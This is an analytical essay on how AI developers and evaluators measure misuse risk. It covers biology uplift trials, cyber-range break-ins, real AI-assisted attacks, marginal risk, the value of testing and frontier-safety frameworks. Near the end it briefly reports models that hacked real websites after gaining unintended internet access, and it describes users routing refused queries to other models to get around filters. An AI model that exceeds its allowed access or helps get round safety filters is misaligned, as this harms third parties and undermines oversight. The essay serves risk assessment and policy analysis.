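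Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group. That was too few successes to measure a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

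The result is evidence against a very large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for written protocols, about 19 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four.

There are also signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one of those four, the rate was 68.8% for the AI group and 55.3% for the comparison group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly every session, but they made many such comparisons, and one could easily come out significant by chance.

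The researchers also divided the work into 22 stages, and at 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the stage was larger in the AI group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Part of the explanation is that experts write most biology tests in technical language. An expert will often notice when a model gives a wrong answer, but a novice may not, and may not know what to ask next.

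The novices may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But more use alone would probably not have helped, because people who used the models more did no better on the only task with enough successes to make the comparison.

Tacit knowledge probably accounts for some of the gap too. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something with your hands. But more than half of each group completed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. On another task, which depended heavily on analysis, the models often gave wrong answers, and this caused some of the novices' failures.

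The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask another person for advice.

### How much newer models weaken these findings

The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Newer models have probably reduced wrong answers more than they have eased the manual work. The trial is still good evidence that a high test score does not guarantee success in a laboratory, but it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

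Anthropic has also become less confident that its models can't meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous research. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to give such help, but the evidence for current models is "no longer certain".

In one of the report's five cases of possible biological misuse, Anthropic's filters restricted a scientist to the company's weakest models, which helped mainly with data analysis and study design. In another case, the newer Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

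The cases show that skilled researchers want this help and that a recent model can do a lot of their desk work. It is unclear whether the model also speeds up their laboratory work. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm, and it does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Its search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

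### Cyberattacks on practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break into them. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish, on a small and weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

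That was in April 2026. AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The table gives the figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

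| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row do not prove perfect reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve attempts about 5% of the time. But the improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol is clear. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

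The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might notice a 15-hour attack and stop it.

AISI said that its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the Critical level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's test is closest to the second.

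Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test of the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra can attack a whole network is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can find flaws in the best-protected products.

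Results in this field go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was every eight months. The revision raised the implied annual growth from slightly less than threefold to nearly sixfold. By the time Help Net Security published *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models had already exceeded AISI's projections.

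### Real attackers

People have also used AI in successful cyberattacks. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator with apparent links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government body. Members of an extortion group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, and reached about 200 other organisations by breaking into a company that served them.

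In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. Anthropic says a single operator could sustain a campaign that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. The attackers used Anthropic's less capable models, not Fable or Mythos. The harm was serious, but it was mainly data theft and extortion, far less severe than the catastrophes that developers' frameworks describe.

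Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

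Better detection may explain some of this rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also included only accounts for which they had enough detail. Because the score is the sum of three components, an account can score highly with no known victim, so a high score does not mean that an attack worked.

They also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. This fits Anthropic's view that AI lets less skilled people do more. But the sample may miss many of the most skilled attackers, who may be better at avoiding detection or prefer models they can run themselves.

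Neither source has a control group. Some of these attackers would have broken into the same organisations without Claude, perhaps more slowly, but the cases don't show how many. Anthropic's investigators used their judgement to estimate how much AI helped, whereas Anthropic's planning trial in biology measured the difference AI made directly.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and manipulation

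Developers usually report on chemical and biological weapons together, which can hide how little testing chemistry gets. Anthropic's February report has a table of evidence on both kinds of weapon, but every test in it is about biology. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also covers both in one section, but the section concentrates on biological agents, and only one of the tests it lists has chemistry in its name.

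Other evidence includes the chemistry scores that CSIS reports and AISI's research on more than 30 leading AI systems, which covers chemistry. But without a public trial like those in biology, it is hard to say how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic ranks chemical weapons lower because of their smaller scale, not because of any finding that models are worse at chemistry.

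Public discussion of how much AI adds to the danger of nuclear and radiological weapons consists mostly of arguments, such as Anthropic's about materials and Allison and Herzog's about states. Neither includes a test of what a person can do with a model. The people best able to run such a test work for governments under strict secrecy, so the lack of published results is poor evidence that the risk is small.

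Manipulation is much easier to test. A researcher can randomly assign volunteers to talk with a model or not, then ask both groups about their opinions. Researchers have already run trials of AI's effect on political persuasion. These trials can show whether a conversation changes what people think that day, but it is hard to infer from them how a long campaign would affect an election, where people also hear from friends, journalists and the other side.

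Records of real deception show how many people an operation reached, but not how much AI changed the outcome. In April 2026, Anthropic found a company using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Without AI, this would have required a large staff, so AI clearly increased the scale of the operation. But the case does not show that an AI persona is better than a human swindler at deceiving a given person.

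### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk a model creates compared with what people could do without it, so it depends heavily on the baseline. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.5 times over the internet alone, but for someone who already had the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the gain would be only 1.5 times (63 divided by 42).

Anthropic estimates how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' systems. It also estimates an "absolute" risk, the risk there would be if every developer had models and safeguards like its own. In February 2026 it rated both as very low but not negligible for known chemical and biological weapons.

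Meta made this kind of comparison when it released a coding model for anyone to download. It tested the model against three others that people could already download. The new model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. It also did no better than the others on the biology tests. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk.

That is reasonable as long as the older models are available to everyone. But people who download the model can retrain it to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities, and Meta did not test what it could do after that. A harmful ability that appeared only after retraining would not show up in the comparison. Meta plans to look at this in future.

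In cybersecurity, AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025 and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It warned, however, that downloadable models might not match the most recent advances. If they do catch up quickly, a developer that restricts its own model's cyber abilities delays attackers by only a few months.

Some users in biology already switch models when Claude refuses. Anthropic investigated a platform that served virologists in countries where Claude is not available, and found that its operators had set it up to send another company's model the questions Claude would refuse.

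A developer should therefore look at marginal risk to judge what its own safeguards will achieve. But every company's marginal risk could be small while the total was large, so a government that wants to know how dangerous AI has become needs to look at absolute risk.

### Whether the results can be compared

The published results measure different things, and each is a different distance from actual harm.

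| Result | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a written biology test | What the model knows | Whether a person can use the knowledge |
| Grade in the planning trial | How good a plan people write | Whether anyone could carry it out |
| Completion rate in the laboratory trial | Whether novices can do safe stand-in tasks | Getting materials, and combining the tasks |
| Break-ins to a practice network | Whether a model can carry out an attack alone | Active defenders, safeguards and the damage done |
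| Risk scores of banned accounts | How worrying real misuse looks | Whether attacks succeeded, and what AI changed |

The break-in is the closest to a complete attack. Someone with the same model and no safeguards would mainly need a target and a way to profit from it, while someone with an excellent biological plan would still have most of the work to do. A 100% success rate in one test and 63% in another therefore don't show that AI adds more to the danger in cybersecurity, though it may.

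Part of the apparent difference between the domains comes from testing different generations of AI. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, while AISI's test used models from late 2026. Older models look weak in cybersecurity too. Meta compared its own model with three established models from 2025, and none of them fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even with hints. Those were not the strongest models of their time, but that result alone would have been reassuring about cyber risk.

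Ratios are also misleading without a baseline rate of attacks. Suppose AI doubles the number of successful attacks in one domain from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, and in another doubles the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Both risks double, but AI adds 1,000 attacks a year in the first domain and, on average, one every 10,000 years in the second. To compare the harm, a developer would also need to know how bad each attack would be. Models like those from Righetti and SaferAI are meant to convert uplift into harm in this way.

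A fairer comparison would use the same generation of models and the same kind of person in both domains. For example, researchers could give one group of novices a safe stand-in for a biological project and another group a practice network to attack, and let half of each group use AI. The results would show where AI helps novices more, though they would not rank the domains by expected harm. On current evidence, AI clearly adds a great deal to what an attacker can do in cybersecurity. In biology, it clearly improves plans and written work, but the effect of the latest models on laboratory work is unknown.

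### Why some domains have more evidence

Cyber tests are cheap to repeat. At the median cost per run, AISI's twelve runs with GPT-6.2 Astra used about $2,000 of computing, although the network took five months to design, build and secure. The laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time to produce one comparison, with 153 people attending an average of 37 four-hour sessions each.

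The number of alarming results depends partly on the number of tests. Suppose two domains are equally dangerous and any test in either has a 30% chance of an alarming result. If researchers run 20 tests in one and two in the other, they should expect six alarming results in the first and fewer than one in the second.

Evidence from real misuse also depends on where people look and what they can recognise. Data theft is often discovered when the thieves try to sell the data or demand a ransom, but dangerous biological work can look like ordinary research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported six cases of people using Claude in work on conventional weapons, a new category since its previous threat report. The misuse may have been new, or the company may have become better at finding it.

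But some of the extra evidence in cybersecurity reflects a real difference in how much AI helps, because the features that make cyberattacks easy to test also make it easier to train a model to do them and easier for an attacker to use the model. The shortage of public tests on chemical and nuclear weapons has more to do with secrecy, safety and developers' choices about what to test, so it is not a good reason to rank those domains low.

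## Whether the largest risk should get the most testing

A developer that knew exactly how dangerous each misuse domain was would still have to decide how to divide its testing among them, and the most dangerous domain would not necessarily deserve the most testing. Risk analysts have had much the same debate about counter-terrorism spending.

### Ranking risks and reducing them

In the 2000s, several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect, including one that the Department of Homeland Security used, scored each risk by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that nobody can use such scores to divide a defensive budget well, because the money should go where it reduces risk most, and a score does not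 show how much of a risk can be removed or at what cost.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a defender has a budget of 10 and one possible measure against each risk.

| Risk | Expected harm | Cost of the measure | Harm it prevents | Harm prevented per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 15 | 3 |

A defender who starts with the largest risk spends everything on A and prevents 20 units of harm, while spending the same money on B and C would prevent 40.

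In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) used simple simulations to compare ways of allocating a budget. Funding the largest risks first achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction. It typically did better than that, but Cox had set up the simulations to favour the simple scores. Prioritising by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets.

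The formula can also misestimate a risk because it ignores correlations between its parts. Suppose a site is open to attack half the time, and attackers can see when it is and attack whenever it is, and only then. Threat and vulnerability are both 50%, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a successful attack, but the true chance is 50%. An AI developer would make the same mistake by multiplying today's rate of attempted attacks by the success rate with a very capable model, because access to such a model would also lead more people to try.

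The same problem arises outside terrorism. *Resource Allocation*, a chapter on biosecurity budgets, notes that the species judged most dangerous often get the highest priority for funding, although a risk ranking gives little or no information about value for money. It also says many biosecurity activities are likely to have diminishing returns, so the best use of the first dollar may be a poor use of the millionth.

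The National Research Council had made a related point about DHS's biological assessment, that only the decisions following an assessment can reduce the risk. The Council therefore wanted faster software for officials and a rapid first estimate for newly recognised threats, to determine whether a detailed study was necessary.

### What a test is worth

An evaluation doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it is useful if it could lead the developer to act differently, such as by adding a safeguard, delaying a release or lifting a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary.

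Suppose restricting a model reduces its benefits by 10 units, and releasing it without restrictions causes 50 units of harm if it is dangerous and none if it isn't. The table, which again uses invented numbers, shows the value of a perfect test.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
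| 2% | Release | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 20% | Either | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | Restrict | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The risk is highest in the last row, but the test is worth the most in the middle row, because that is where the developer does not know what to do. The test is worth ten times as much there as in the first row and eight times as much as in the last.

Severity still matters. If a dangerous model would cause 500 units of harm instead of 50, the probability of danger at which the developer is least sure whether to restrict it falls from 20% to 2%, and a test at that point is worth 9.8. Testing for the worst harms is therefore most valuable early, while the danger still seems unlikely. Once the danger becomes fairly likely, the developer should restrict the model anyway, so another test of the same ability adds little.

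A developer that considers a pandemic the worst outcome has good reason to start testing for it before other harms, but that isn't a reason to keep giving biology the most tests after the main decision is made.

### Biology after the first threshold

Anthropic already acts as though its leading models have crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and it reserves its expensive uplift trials for weaker models. The table supports this choice, although a developer that matched testing to danger would run the trials on its leading models instead. In February 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a major commercial model, had only the company's baseline protections, and a trial could have led Anthropic to strengthen them.

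The best reason to keep testing frontier models in biology is that it is still unclear whether they have crossed the second threshold, for novel weapons. Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below it. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's assessments have been moving towards the middle row of the table, where a good test is most useful.

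However, Anthropic has already taken many of the precautions that such a test might have prompted. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. Confirming the danger might therefore change little for the public.

A reassuring result could change more than an alarming one. In February, Anthropic warned that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously harm beneficial research, and it was not sure that the benefits to society would outweigh that harm. A test that showed which kinds of help are dangerous would let the company unblock the rest. For a model that is already heavily restricted, much of the value of these evaluations may lie in finding out what is safe to allow, although developers usually present them as a way to catch dangerous models.

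A result above the threshold would still have some effect. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to respond by protecting against a wider set of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on early detection and response, which blocking queries does not accomplish.

The tests may not be good enough to answer the question. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the novel-weapons threshold, but think this level of testing will likely be too shallow for more powerful models, especially as the time before release gets shorter. They want Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and run more evaluations with human participants.

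Even a perfect capability test would leave most of the uncertainty about the risk unresolved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report estimates that each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19, that each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these ranges gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker, a 400-fold difference. Testing a model mostly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. Even if a test established that chance exactly, the risk would still span a 40-fold range. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, and his main objections concern how often people would try and whether a weapon would be used, which no test of a model can resolve.

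### Testing the safeguards instead

If a developer already assumes that a model can help with known weapons, the open question is whether the model's safeguards work. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new general way to bypass its biological filters, and in February it reported more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic learned from this program and other outside testing that it was taking longer than it had hoped to fix such weaknesses.

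The program tested how well the filters worked when they were on, so it would not have revealed that traffic from Anthropic's contractors went unfiltered for eleven months. Anthropic's February report describes regular checks that sent identical prompts to three platforms to confirm that the filters blocked the same content on each, and the contractor traffic was unfiltered at the time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this gap the most serious disclosure in the August report. After discovering it, Anthropic retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk from known weapons from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company had learned nothing new about what its models could do. It would have learned more about this risk from an inexpensive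 check of which traffic the filters covered than from another trial with novices.

### What saturation does to confidence

A saturated test can't change a decision, because every new model gets the same result. A developer can therefore run many saturated tests in its top-ranked domain and learn very little.

The clearest published case of saturation concerns automated AI research rather than biology. Anthropic tests whether its models could replace its own researchers. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the ceiling on most tasks in one internal set of tests. On another set, it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic then based its decision primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff. None thought the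 model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

By August, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

When a test saturates, the developer should be less confident in its rating, because it has lost a reason to believe the model is safe. It needs other evidence to report the same rating with the same confidence.

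Harder tests can restore some of that evidence. Anthropic built one from problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3% of the problems and an unreleased model, Model 2, found 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Two more gains of 12.5 points would take a model past that score, so the new test may be informative for only a few model generations.

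Tests for novel biological weapons may not be saturated, but nobody knows which score would indicate danger. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about creative biological engineering, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because it could not connect the score to its threshold, and said it had not yet worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most. Until it does, a higher score on the same questions would not help it decide whether a model has crossed that threshold.

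Sudden progress is harder still to detect. Mowshowitz expects AI models' abilities or behaviour to change suddenly at tipping points as the models grow. He wrote this about misaligned AI, but his view of biological weapons also allows for sudden jumps in risk, because only one or a few obstacles may be holding an attacker back. If so, a modest improvement that removes the last obstacle could matter more than a large improvement elsewhere, and average test scores would give little warning.

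Anthropic argued in February that when models improve gradually, evidence about one generation partly applies to the next. That is reasonable, but progress did not stay gradual for long. Mowshowitz judged the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to be worth several ordinary releases. A developer that relies on gradual progress should leave a wide margin below its thresholds and retest sooner than planned after an unusually large jump in any domain.

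### Favouring what is easy to measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts a domain under its strictest commitments only if the company can measure the danger. This requirement is useful because a promise to act at a threshold means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it.

Anthropic's policy has no such requirement. The company says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This lets the policy cover novel weapons, for which good tests don't exist. But Anthropic admits people may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, which makes the commitment harder to enforce.

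The drawback of OpenAI's rule is that the state of testing affects which dangers get firm commitments. Cyberattacks satisfy the rule easily, but secrecy makes nuclear weapons difficult to test for, however much a model could help someone build one.

OpenAI's research categories, which include nuclear and radiological weapons, are a partial answer. The company says it will improve its threat models for these areas, work on better tests and share summaries where feasible. An internal safety group reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the framework. But OpenAI sets no deadline for producing a usable test. It plans to heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model has dangerous nuclear abilities, but it would have to detect those abilities first.

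OpenAI also saves effort by using its biological tests as indicators of chemical weapons risk, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. This is a sensible first check because the two fields share many skills. But it could still miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry, and a difference in severity is not evidence that biological tests can replace chemical ones.

Anthropic also sometimes favours domains that are easier to measure. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". Its two better reasons are that models are probably strongest at AI research and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats.

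Cost is a legitimate reason to run more tests in one domain than another, as Cox's simulations suggest, but a poor reason to leave a domain without any commitment. Where no good test exists, building one may be the best use of the money, since the developer can reuse the test on many later models. OpenAI's general approach to testing would also suit a developer with many domains to cover. It combines cheap tests that OpenAI can repeat for every model with occasional deeper studies to check those tests.

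### Early warning and lessons that carry over

Anthropic also argues that rare catastrophes are hard to see coming, so it prefers prevention to learning from experience. This argument directly supports safeguards, but it also makes tests more valuable. If there are no small biological attacks to learn from, a developer has to get its warning from evaluations. In cybersecurity, real incidents can provide some of that warning.

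Warning signs help only if someone is watching for them. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. There were warning signs, but they did not reach anyone in time, and Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Better monitoring would probably have helped more than another test of whether the models could hack.

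Monitoring can also serve several domains at once. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because cyberattacks and weapons projects may both consist of requests that each look harmless. This disadvantages customers who want the company to keep none of their data.

The other reason is that work on one threat may prepare a developer for others. Cox's *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009) shows that a simple priority list handles such connections badly because it scores each activity separately, while the benefits of different activities are often correlated. For example, two biology tests that rely on the same assumption about how novices learn could both be wrong if that assumption is false. A developer that has run the first may gain more from a lower-ranked test that does not share the assumption than from the second.

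A developer can test how far lessons carry over from one domain to another. Anthropic measured its defences against distillation, in which rivals copy its models, by training models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what the copies gained in coding and cyber skills, but the results in biology were mixed. A developer that had measured only coding and cyber skills would have overestimated its protection in biology.
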